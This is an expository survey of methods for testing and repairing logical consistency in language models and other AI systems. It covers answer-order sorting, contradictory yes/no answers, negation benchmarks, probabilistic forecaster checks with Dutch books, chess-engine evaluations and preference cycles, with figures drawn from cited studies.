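A program can sort the options before the model reads them, for example alphabetically. Every order then produces the same input, so the system as a whole meets the requirement exactly. Sorting takes almost no computation, works with models whose internals are not public, and avoids the rounding differences that come from adding terms in another order.

However, the answer still depends on the order the programmer chose. A model that always picks the first option breaks the requirement if the options aren't sorted, because a different option can come first. Sorting the options alphabetically fixes this, because the model then always picks the alphabetically first one. Given Lyon, Nice and Paris, it answers Lyon whatever order the user lists them in. Unlike a loan model that rejects everyone, it gives different answers to different questions, but it is right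 no more often than chance if alphabetical order is unrelated to the right answer.

Sorting can also hide the weaknesses of a better model. Gemma 2B answered 56.3% of the science questions correctly on average, but only 26.9% correctly in every order. If alphabetical order is neither better nor worse for it than a typical order, sorting would raise the second figure to about 56% without making the model any better at science. Set-LLM, with an accuracy of 65.0%, and the version that ignores word order altogether, with 32.1%, also meet the requirement exactly, so only accuracy distinguishes these systems.

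Sorting also turns a dependence on order into a dependence on wording. Suppose a judge picks the first of two answers whenever it is unsure. If a program sorts the answers alphabetically, an answer that begins with "Although" comes before one that begins with "The", whichever the user lists first. Anyone who knows this can win close comparisons by starting with a word early in the alphabet. Swapping the two answers cannot reveal the problem, because the program undoes the swap. A tester can find it by running the judge once with the answers sorted alphabetically and once with them sorted in reverse, which applies the original order test to the model behind the sorting program.

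## Yes-or-no answers that cannot all be true

A model can give the same answer to every wording and every order of a question and still contradict itself across different questions. For example, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) report in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* that the question-answering model Macaw answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?", but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?"

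Any two of these answers could be true together, so the inconsistency shows only when all three runs are compared. For example, if sparrows were not birds, birds could have feet and sparrows could lack them.

A model accepts a statement if it answers yes, accepts the statement's negation if it answers no, and accepts neither if it answers "unknown". Consistency requires that everything the model accepts could be true at once.

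### How many runs each rule takes

The number of runs needed to detect Macaw's fault depends on what the tester already knows. A tester who knows that sparrows have feet needs only the last answer, so for them the fault is an ordinary error. A tester who knows only that birds have feet needs two answers, the yes to "bird" and the no to "feet". A tester who relies only on the model's answers needs all three. The table gives the number of runs for the most common rules.

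| Rule | Runs | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation get opposite answers | 2 | Yes to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" |
| Two incompatible statements do not both get a yes | 2 | Yes to both "Does CO₂ increase the number of polar bears?" and "Does CO₂ decrease it?" |
| A yes to p rules out a no to q, if the tester knows that p implies q | 2 | Yes to "Is Rex a dog?", no to "Is Rex an animal?" |
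| A yes to p and a yes to "p implies q" rule out a no to q | 3 | Yes to "Is it raining?" and "If it is raining, is the street wet?", no to "Is the street wet?" |
| Transitivity | 3 | Yes to "Is Ann older than Ben?" and "Is Ben older than Cara?", no to "Is Ann older than Cara?" |

The albatross answers come from Llama 2 70B, as Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*. The polar-bear questions are opposites but not negations of each other. Answering no to both is acceptable because the number of bears might not change.

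### No fixed number of runs is enough

Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, use three statements about a train: it arrives at 8 or at 9, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9. A program that compares the statements two at a time finds no conflict. Checking every group of three would catch this one, but longer conflicts exist. Here is one with five statements:

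1. Ann came to the party.
2. If Ann came, Ben came.
3. If Ben came, Cara came.
4. If Cara came, Dan came.
5. Dan did not come.

The five statements cannot all be true, but any four of them can. Without statement 1, the rest could all be true if nobody came. Without statement 3, the rest could be true if only Ann and Ben came, and without statement 5, the rest could be true if everyone came.

The same pattern works at any length. Take the n + 1 statements p(1), "p(i) implies p(i+1)" for each i from 1 to n − 1, and "not p(n)". Without p(1), the rest hold when every p is false. Without "p(j) implies p(j+1)", the rest hold when p(1) to p(j) are true and the others are false. Without "not p(n)", the rest hold when every p is true.

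Suppose a model accepts all n + 1 statements and answers "unknown" to every other question. Its answers conflict, but no n of its runs are enough to show this, because a consistent model could produce the same n runs by accepting only the statements accepted in them and answering "unknown" to everything else. Setting n = k gives a violation that takes k + 1 runs to show, so full logical consistency is not k-safety for any k.

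Every conflict among the answers shows up in finitely many runs because, by the compactness theorem of logic, a set of statements can all be true together if every finite selection from it can. Consistency therefore differs from a limit on mean response time, which no finite number of runs can refute.

The proof works only if the model may answer "unknown". If it must answer yes or no to every question, the tester can also ask whether Ben came and whether Cara came. The answers go from yes for Ann to no for Dan, so they switch somewhere, perhaps between Ben and Cara. Since the model accepts "If Ben came, Cara came", three runs are then enough to show that its answers cannot all be true.

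Suppose a model answers yes or no to every statement built with "and", "or", "not" and "if", and never breaks a rule that links a compound statement to its parts. Its answers then match some assignment of true and false to the simplest statements, so they are consistent. Each rule involves at most three runs, so full consistency is a 3-safety property for a model that always answers yes or no. Real models can decline to answer, and most testers see only the answers to questions somebody asked, so conflicts among more than three answers still matter in practice.

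He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, study the same problem for claims that a system collects from many documents. They prove that for any N of at least 3, there are N(N − 1)/2 claims that cannot all be true, even though any two of them can be true together. Their proof uses graph colouring. In a similar example, ten people are divided among nine teams, and for each pair of people there is a claim that the two are on different teams. The 45 claims cannot all be true, because at least two people must share a team, but any 44 of them can be true together.

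They also describe sets in which every claim matters. Suppose there is a ring of lamps, with one claim for each pair of neighbours, either "same state" or "different states". The claims are consistent exactly when the number of "different" claims is even, so changing any one claim changes whether the set is consistent. A judge that overlooks a single claim can therefore do no better than guess.

Checking pairs can also produce too many false alarms, as Song and colleagues point out. Twenty statements form 190 pairs. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm for 85% of consistent sets of twenty.

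### Rewriting a question with "not"

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* tests the two-run rules on 350 families of questions, 50 for each of seven kinds of reasoning. Each family has a base question and four rewritten versions, all made from templates and checked by hand. Most rewrites, such as a double negation, keep the answer. One reverses it by changing a question like "Is the ground wet?" to "Is the ground not wet?" The possible answers are "Yes", "No" and "Cannot be determined".

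The paper calls a family consistent only if all five answers match the reference answers, so the score partly measures accuracy, as it does in the tests with reworded theorems.

GPT-5.4 did worst on nested negation, such as a triple negation of "Cats are mammals". It was consistent on 50% of those families without reasoning and on 94% with high reasoning effort. With only 50 families, the margin of error on the 50% figure is about 14 points either way, much smaller than the 44-point improvement.

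Reasoning still left the model's overall rate at 86.6%, because consistency on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%. GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions of this kind, wrongly each time. It gave this answer to 38 of the 50 double negations but to only 5 of the 50 questions in another version. At least 33 families therefore got "Cannot be determined" for one version and a definite answer for another version with the same meaning, so two runs contradict each other whatever the right answer is.

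### Rules as formulas over probabilities

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) test rules on twelve models that have only learned to continue text. The models have 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Each rule in their ProbCT tests is a formula about which next words are acceptable. For example, if "dog" is acceptable after "A golden retriever is a", then "mammal" must be too.

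A word's probability is a poor measure of whether it is acceptable, because all the acceptable words share the probability. Richardson and colleagues therefore raise the odds of each word according to how many plausible next words there seem to be. They treat the results as independent probabilities and compute how likely the formula is to hold. The model passes if this probability is higher than it would be if fair coin flips decided each answer, which is 3/4 for an implication, 7/8 for transitivity and 1/2 for "exactly one of these two".

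The table shows the share of examples that the smallest and largest model in each family passed.

| Model | Transitivity | Implication | Negation | Incompatible categories | Incompatible places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 81.0% | 79.7% | 18.5% | 48.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 40.4% | 45.2% | 19.2% | 54.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 52.7% | 68.7% | 23.1% | 64.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 35.2% | 50.0% | 22.7% | 60.0% | 16.1% |
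| Qwen 3, 0.6B | 76.4% | 82.8% | 17.2% | 58.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 3, 14B | 56.4% | 64.1% | 20.9% | 65.9% | 12.6% |

The negation rule requires that exactly one of "is a dog" and "is not a dog" be acceptable. If their probabilities are a and b, the rule holds with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). This probability exceeds 1/2 exactly when one of a and b is above 1/2 and the other is below. The models therefore put both a and b on the same side of 1/2 in about four out of five cases.

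Larger models did worse on implication and transitivity. Richardson and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' tendency to give the specific premise ("dog") a higher probability than the broader conclusion ("mammal"), whereas the smallest Gemma model more often did the reverse. They caution that this does not mean larger models are worse at reasoning.

The scoring explains part of the effect. Suppose a model gives the premise probability 0.9 and the conclusion 0.6. The implication fails with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so it holds with probability 0.64, below the 3/4 needed to pass. A model that gives both statements 0.1 scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91 and passes almost vacuously, because it hardly accepts the premise.

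### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of open questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The two answers must differ.

The dataset contains 105,048 examples built from six existing tests of factual knowledge, logical reasoning and answering questions about images, with the questions negated using "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". Only questions whose original version the model answered correctly are counted, so repeating the same answer to the negated version is incorrect as well as inconsistent.

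Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of the answers stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 39.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 52.0% and Llama 3.1 8B in 71.1%. The Llama figure covers only the four tests without images. Yoon and colleagues measured confidence for the open models, which repeated an answer more often when they had originally been more confident in it.

They then looked inside Gemma 3 12B to see how "not" changes the answer. The word weakens the steps that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens an alternative of the same kind that the model favours, such as "Paris". In one component of the network, the weight on the words that identify the answer ("Spain") fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated the same answer. So "not" also had an effect when the model failed, but a weaker one. Models may still treat some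 of these odd questions as typing errors.

A model can also fail because it favours one alternative answer. For example, if it tends to answer "Paris" to any negated question about capitals, it will get "What is not the capital of France?" wrong.

### Choosing answers that fit together

Mitchell and colleagues' method, ConCoRD, corrects a batch of answers without retraining the model. It works in three steps:

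1. The model proposes possible answers to each question, with a probability for each.
2. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, compares the answers in pairs and reports how confident it is in each relation.
3. A program chooses one answer per question so that the total score is as high as possible.

In a simplified form, accepting a statement that has probability p multiplies the score by p/(1 − p), and breaking a relation with confidence c multiplies it by 1 − c. Suppose the model gives "A sparrow is a bird" a probability of 0.95 and "A sparrow has feet" a probability of 0.4, and the second model is 90% confident that the first implies the second. The scores are:

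| Bird? | Feet? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 19 × 0.67 = 12.7 |
| No | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0.67 |

The program therefore changes the answer about feet to yes. When there are many questions, it cannot try every combination of answers, so it takes logarithms, which turn the products into sums, and passes the problem to a MaxSAT solver. The solver searches for the assignment whose satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight.

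Mitchell and colleagues tested two versions of Macaw on 12,636 facts about 85 things such as animals. Using estimated relations, the program raised the smaller version's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false and missed yeses, from 0.831 to 0.914. It also raised the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied from 83.5% to 92.0%. When the program used rules that people had collected instead, the answers satisfied slightly more rules (93.4%), but F1 reached only 0.862.

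The gains on questions about images were smaller. The accuracy of one model, LXMERT, rose from 65.6% to 70.6%. ConCoRD chose between the model's two most likely answers, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 82.4%. The best second model and the best balance between the two models varied from task to task, so a developer needs labelled examples to tune the method.

ConCoRD uses only relations between pairs of statements. It can correct the sparrow answer because the second model supplies the fact that birds have feet. The three train statements would pass its check because no two of them conflict.

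QXR, a method by He and colleagues, can handle conflicts among any number of claims. It asks a language model whether a group of claims is consistent. If it is not, QXR repeatedly splits the group to find a minimal conflict, which is an inconsistent set of claims that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. It then deletes a few claims to break the conflicts it has found, and checks again.

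With a perfect judge, finding a conflict of k claims among m takes on the order of k log m judgments. For three claims among 1,000, that is a few dozen judgments, compared with 166 million to check every group of three. Finding the smallest set of claims to delete is NP-hard, so QXR uses a fast approximation. In the tests, it kept substantially more valid claims than asking the judge about all the claims at once, but it can still delete valid claims when the judge is wrong.

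### Asking the question and its negation

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, apply the negation rule while the model is answering. The model receives premises and a statement H, and must decide whether the premises make H true, make it false or leave it unknown. The answer for "not H" follows from the answer for H, with true and false swapped and "unknown" unchanged. The procedure is:

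1. Ask about H and about "not H". If the answers are definite and opposite, return the answer for H.
2. If either answer is "unknown", ask about that statement again and request the missing premise.
3. If only one answer is definite by then, derive the answer for H from it.
4. If both are still "unknown", ask two yes-or-no questions: whether the premises imply H, and whether they imply "not H". If exactly one gets a yes, it decides the answer. Otherwise, return "unknown".
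5. If both answers are definite but conflict, ask the model to choose between them.

Huang and colleagues tested this on 204 problems from FOLIO, a set of logic questions. They used the versions written as formulas so that the negation is exact. The premises neither prove nor disprove 69 of the statements.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.7% → 68.1% | 42.2% → 49.0% |
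| "Unknown" answers | 57.4% → 53.9% | 75.5% → 58.8% |
| Definite answers to the 69 undecided problems | 8 → 8 | 13 → 21 |
| Average number of calls per problem | 1 → 4.36 | 1 → 4.91 |

Claude improved overall but did worse on the undecided problems, where it became more likely to give a definite answer that the premises do not support. Huang and colleagues did not test whether asking the original question four or five times and taking a vote would do as well.

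The guarantee is narrower than the negation rule for the whole system because it covers only one use of the procedure. Within that use, the returned answer always fits some consistent pair of answers for H and "not H". But a user who later asks about "not H" starts a new procedure, which asks about "not H" and "not not H". Because these prompts are different, the second result may contradict the first. A program could prevent this by removing double negations and always asking about each pair in the same form, just as it could sort the options of a multiple-choice question.

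### Training a model to respect "not"

Yoon and colleagues retrained Gemma 3 12B to change its answer when a question is negated. Their method, ALiT, enlarges the shift that "not" already causes in the model's scores until another answer scores highest. The new answer must lead by more when the model was more confident in its original answer. On the kind of questions used in training, the share of answers that changed rose from 58.1% to 96.6%, and on five other tests it rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. Accuracy on the original questions stayed about the same.

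Three standard training methods changed at least as many answers but satisfied the rule through shortcuts. With two of them, about half of the new answers no longer belonged to the right category, so a question about cities might get an answer that isn't a city. The third kept the right category but gave nearly the same replacement every time. On the kind of questions used in training, the most common answer in a category made up 92% of its answers on average.

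That third method failed when the answer it usually substituted was the one to avoid. In those cases, it lowered the share of changed answers from 34.2% before training to 18.8%, while ALiT raised the share to 40.2%.

### Consistent and wrong

Consistent answers can still be false. Suppose a model accepts that whales are fish, that all fish have gills and that whales have gills. These answers are consistent, although the first and third are false.

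A repair can replace a true answer with a false one. Suppose a model gives "A whale is a fish" a probability of 0.9 and "A whale has gills" a probability of 0.3. It answers yes to the first and no to the second, so only its second answer is right. The second model is 95% confident that being a fish implies having gills. By the scoring above, keeping both answers gives 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, changing the first to no gives 1, and changing the second to yes gives 9 × 0.43 = 3.9. ConCoRD would pick the last option, making the two answers consistent but both wrong. The method improves accuracy when a model's confident answers are mostly right, as they were in the tests by Mitchell and colleagues.

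A model that always answers "unknown" is also consistent, since it satisfies every rule in the table of run counts. On the 204 FOLIO problems it would be right 69 times, or 34%, not far below the 42.2% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored with a single call. In early versions of their method, Huang and colleagues found that discouraging "unknown" in general did not reliably reduce its use and sometimes caused errors on problems where it was the correct answer.

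Answers can also break a rule and still be sensible. Most people would say that birds fly, that a penguin is a bird and that a penguin does not fly. These answers have the same form as Macaw's answers about the sparrow, but they are sensible because "birds fly" allows exceptions, while the rule treats it as "every bird flies". To apply the rule, a tester has to put "every" in the question. Such exceptions may also explain why ConCoRD's answers were less accurate with the hand-collected rules than with relations that the second model estimated for each case.

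Questions in ordinary language can also look like negations of each other when they are not. If a factory has never polluted the river, the natural answer to both "Has it stopped polluting the river?" and "Is it still polluting the river?" is no.

The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) asks models whether conclusions about probabilities follow from given statements. Across five ways of asking, average accuracy ranged from 67.6% to 71.4% for the plain questions and from 29.2% to 58.4% for the negated ones. Individual models lost the most accuracy on questions of the form "Does it not follow that...?" In ordinary English, such a question usually invites the listener to agree that the conclusion does follow. A model that answers yes for that reason reads the question as many people would, but the test marks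 the answer wrong if the conclusion follows.

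## Forecasts and evaluations that contradict each other

Testers often don't know the right answers. Nobody can grade a forecast about 2028 before 2028, and no person can reliably grade the judgment of a chess program that beats every human player. In these cases, the main evidence available is how outputs relate to each other, because a tester can see that two outputs contradict each other without knowing the right answer to either question.

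### Rules that probabilities must obey

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked language models for the probabilities of future events and checked the answers against ten rules. The table shows six of them. F(A) is the probability the model gives to event A, and each probability takes one run.

| Rule | Runs |
|---|---|
| F(A) + F(not A) = 1 | 2 |
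| F(A) = F(B) if A and B are the same event in different words | 2 |
| F(A) ≤ F(B) if A implies B | 2 |
| F(A) × F(B, given A) = F(A and B) | 3 |
| F(A) + F(B) = F(A or B) + F(A and B) | 4 |
| F(A) = F(A, given B) × F(B) + F(A, given not B) × (1 − F(B)) | 4 |

The fifth rule holds because both sides give the same count in every case: 0 if neither event happens, 1 if exactly one does, and 2 if both do.

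Suppose a model gives rain on Saturday a probability of 0.5, rain on Sunday 0.5, rain on at least one of the days 0.7 and rain on both days 0.1. The first two probabilities should have the same sum as the last two, but they add up to 1.0 and the last two add up to 0.8. Detecting this violation takes all four runs, because any three of the probabilities are consistent with each other. Without the last one, for example, the chance of rain on both days could be 0.3.

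Some violations take more runs to show. Suppose five candidates compete for one post, and a model gives each of them a probability of 0.25 and declines every other question. Any four of these forecasts are consistent, since they add up to 1 and the fifth candidate could have no chance, but all five add up to 1.25. With n + 1 candidates at 1/n each, it takes n + 1 runs to show the contradiction. Full consistency of forecasts, like that of yes-or-no answers, is therefore not a k-safety property for any k.

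### Betting against the forecaster

A forecaster's probability can serve as the price at which it must buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A forecaster that quotes 0.6 for A and 0.5 for "not A" would buy both tickets for a total of 1.1. Exactly one of them pays out, so the forecaster loses 0.1 whatever happens.

The weather forecaster also loses money to a bettor who sells it tickets on Saturday and Sunday for 0.5 each and buys tickets on "at least one day" and "both days" for 0.7 and 0.1. The bettor receives 1.0 and spends 0.8. The two tickets bought always pay exactly as much in total as the two sold, so the forecaster loses 0.2 whatever the weather.

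Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of quotes fits some probability distribution if and only if no combination of bets at those quotes guarantees a profit. Searching for such a combination therefore checks every consistency rule at once, including rules that nobody wrote down.

A Dutch book is a set of bets with a guaranteed profit. To use that profit as a measure of how bad a contradiction is, we have to limit the bets, because doubling every stake doubles the profit. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) allows one ticket in total, which the bettor can divide among the events. Half a ticket on each side of the first example gives a profit of 0.05, as does a quarter of a ticket on each of the four weather events.

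This profit is also the smallest amount by which the quotes must change to become consistent. In the first example, 0.6 and 0.5 can become 0.55 and 0.45. In the second, the quotes can become 0.45, 0.45, 0.75 and 0.15. So whatever the correct probabilities are, at least one quote in each example is off by 0.05 or more.

Paleka and colleagues instead let the price move against the bettor. A bettor who moves the price of an event from p to q earns ln(q/p) if it happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not. Quotes of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for "not A" amount to two prices for A, 0.6 and 0.5. If the bettor moves both to about 0.55, the total profit is about 0.01 whether or not A happens. Paleka and colleagues count a test as failed if the profit is about 0.01 or more. Their measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Quotes of 0.89 for A and 0.01 for "not A" also add up to a total that is 0.1 away from 1,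 but they allow a profit of about 0.057, because they imply an 11% chance and a 1% chance of "not A", which are very different claims.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

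On questions from prediction websites, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini often contradicted itself. It failed 58% of the negation tests, 65% of the tests of the four-run "and/or" rule, and 27% of the tests in which one event implied another.

Forecasters with more violations also tended to have worse Brier scores. Across all ten rules, the correlation was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. It varied greatly between rules. For the F(B, given A) rule it was 0.92 and 0.71, while for negation it was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. Part of the overall correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores, not much below the figures for consistency. A second measure of inconsistency, the number of standard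 deviations between the forecasts and a consistent forecaster's, correlated more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.85 and 0.66.

Andrews and Sarkar found a similar link in 15 newer models. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns without naming the stock, and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in a given range. They asked about 14 events, made up of four basic ranges and their combinations, each in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, so at least one of Mistral's 14 quotes was off by about 0.2 on average. The Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216, but ranking the models by Brier score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by guaranteed profit (a rank correlation of 0.91). Some of the models may have seen the returns in training, which would distort their accuracy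 scores but not invalidate the measure of consistency.

Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. The wording of the prompt mattered more. Irrelevant remarks, such as a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70%, raised the guaranteed profit. The profit fell almost to zero when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, but people who ask one question at a time do not get that benefit.

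The method doesn't require outcomes, so Andrews and Sarkar could also apply it to returns 2, 5 and 10 years ahead, where the profits were 0.007 to 0.008.

A consistent forecaster can still be useless. A forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% never contradicts itself, and one that answers 50% to every question satisfies the negation and rewording rules and the sixth rule in the table. Calibration does not guarantee consistency. Matta and colleagues found that models gave a logically easier question lower confidence than a harder one 31% of the time, and that common methods for improving calibration left such violations unchanged.

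### Making forecasts agree

Paleka and colleagues tested whether removing contradictions from a model's forecasts makes them more accurate, as it might if inconsistent forecasters are less accurate. Their program generates related questions, collects the model's forecasts, and replaces them with the bettor's prices, such as the 0.55 above. With GPT-4o-mini, this made the forecasts more consistent on the rules the program used, but did not reliably improve their consistency on other rules or their accuracy.

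The program does not guarantee consistency even under its own rule. Suppose the model gives a question 0.5, its rewording 0.6, and a rewording of that rewording 0.7. The program compares each question with its rewording, so it returns about 0.55 for the first question and 0.65 for the second, which still disagree.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, explain why making forecasts consistent may not improve them. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second event implies the first, so it cannot be more likely. The nearest consistent pair is 45% and 45%. If the correct values are 50% and 40%, this repair improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the repair makes it wrong.

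In the second case, the total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025. Moving a set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set never raises the total, because the correct probabilities are consistent. But the improvement may be on questions nobody cares about, such as ones the tester added only to look for contradictions.

Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to read all the forecasts in a group of related questions, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise each one. The original forecasts came from GPT-5.1 with web search. They compared the result with simpler methods on 1,587 questions, scoring accuracy only on the original questions:

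| Method | Brier score | Violations of sums that must equal 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. When the trained model could not see the reasoning, its gain in accuracy shrank to 2.7%, so most of the gain came from the evidence behind the forecasts rather than the arithmetic. Part of the gain may also come from having several forecasts, since averaging ten forecasts achieves about two thirds of it.

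Training for accuracy can also improve consistency somewhat. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on forecasting questions cut an 8-billion-parameter model's betting losses by 15% on Paleka and colleagues' published set of questions about events up to 2028, though the model's consistency on negation got worse.

### What a violation proves

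Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general argument. They choose relations P and Q such that whenever inputs satisfy P, the right answers satisfy Q, even if nobody knows those answers. If a model's outputs for such inputs violate Q, at least one output is wrong, but the violation does not show which.

The size of a contradiction can tell us the minimum error. If two evaluations should be equal but differ by 0.6, at least one is off by 0.3 or more. The number of contradictions also limits accuracy. If a tester checks 1,000 separate pairs of outputs and 50 pairs contain a contradiction, at least 50 of the 2,000 outputs are wrong, so accuracy is at most 97.5%.

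The argument fails if Q does not hold for the right answers, for example because a rewording is faulty or because a forecast influences the event. Suppose customers withdraw their money when they read that a bank may fail, so that the bank fails 30% of the time after a published forecast of 30% and 60% of the time after a published forecast of 60%. Each forecast would be accurate if published, although the two contradict each other.

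#### Chess

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). They used four relations that an amateur can check:

- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it does not change the value of the game.
- **Turned board.** If no pawns or castling rights remain, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
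- **Swapped sides.** If White gets Black's position and Black gets White's, the player to move has the same chances as before.
- **Recommended move.** Playing the move that the program considers best should barely change its evaluation.

The table shows how often the evaluation changed by more than a given amount.

| Relation | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
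| Turned board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

The first row is not comparable with the others. Fluri and colleagues evaluated eight versions of each board and recorded the largest difference, which gives the program more chances to fail. They also generated those positions at random, whereas the positions in the other rows came from a database of real games.

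When a model violates the last relation in the list, the error may be in the evaluation before the move, the evaluation after it, or the recommended move itself. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, it put the chance at 0%. The move was a blunder that allowed White to force checkmate.

When the program searched eight times as many positions before each evaluation, the number of violations fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search that evolved positions towards larger contradictions found up to nine times as many severe ones as random sampling did. A program can evidently win nearly all its games against people and still misjudge some positions badly.

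#### Forecasts and court decisions

The same study measured how often two older language models contradicted themselves on forecasts by more than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Four wordings get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for later years move only in the possible direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
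| P(A, given B) × P(B) = P(B, given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The world record for the 100 metres, which cannot get slower over time, is an example of the third relation. The last row looks worst partly because Fluri and colleagues scored it by the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of 0.04 was enough to count as a large violation. Asking the identical question four times produced less than a fifth as many large violations as rewording it, so chance explains only a small part of that row.

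Prompting GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation lowered the violation rate for negation from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the rate for rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. As with the program of Paleka and colleagues, the improvement on one rule did not carry over to others.

For the bail decisions mentioned in the section on monotonicity, Fluri and colleagues created ten altered records for each of 1,560 defendants. For 78 of the defendants (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail on one record and granted it on a worse one. The rate per comparison is probably lower, since each defendant's records allowed several comparisons. There may be no fact about the right decision in these cases, but the two decisions cannot both be right under any standard by which a worse record never helps.

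They also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact in a case rarely changed the prediction. Rewording the fact the model weighted most reversed half of its "no violation" predictions, but only 7% of its "violation" predictions.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Developers often ask a model to compare items two at a time and then build a ranking from its choices. No ranking fits if the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such a cycle proves that at least one comparison is wrong when the question has a right answer, such as which city has more people, but not when the question is a matter of taste. As in the betting argument, someone with these preferences would pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up with the original item and less money.

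Cycles can have any length, but if the model makes a strict choice between every two items, three runs are enough to show that a cycle exists. Suppose the shortest cycle has four or more items, so that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and so on back to A. The model must also choose between A and C. If it chooses C, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If it chooses A, we can leave out B and get a shorter cycle. Either way there is a shorter cycle, so the shortest must have three items. The absence of cycles is therefore a 3-safety property for such a model.

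The proof needs the comparison between A and C. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, but nobody has compared A with C or B with D. Every group of three is missing a comparison, so checking triples finds nothing, and it takes four runs to show the cycle. The same happens if the model outputs a tie for those two pairs and a tie means only "can't tell". Longer cycles of this kind need more runs, so no fixed number is enough. If a tie means "exactly equal", three runs suffice again, because A beating B and B beating C then contradicts a tie between A and C.

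#### Counting the cycles

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) counts cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with a formula that the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published in 1940. In a group of three without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with s wins does so in s(s − 1)/2 groups, so the sum over all items is the number of groups without a cycle. For four items with 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, so the other two of the four groups are cycles. A judge that tosses a coin for each choice produces a cycle in a quarter of all groups on average.

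*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 when they judged long answers to questions. The paper treats a group of three answers as untestable if B has already beaten both A and C, because the remaining comparison cannot complete a cycle. If the rates leave these groups out, a judge choosing at random would produce cycles in a third of the remaining groups instead of a quarter.

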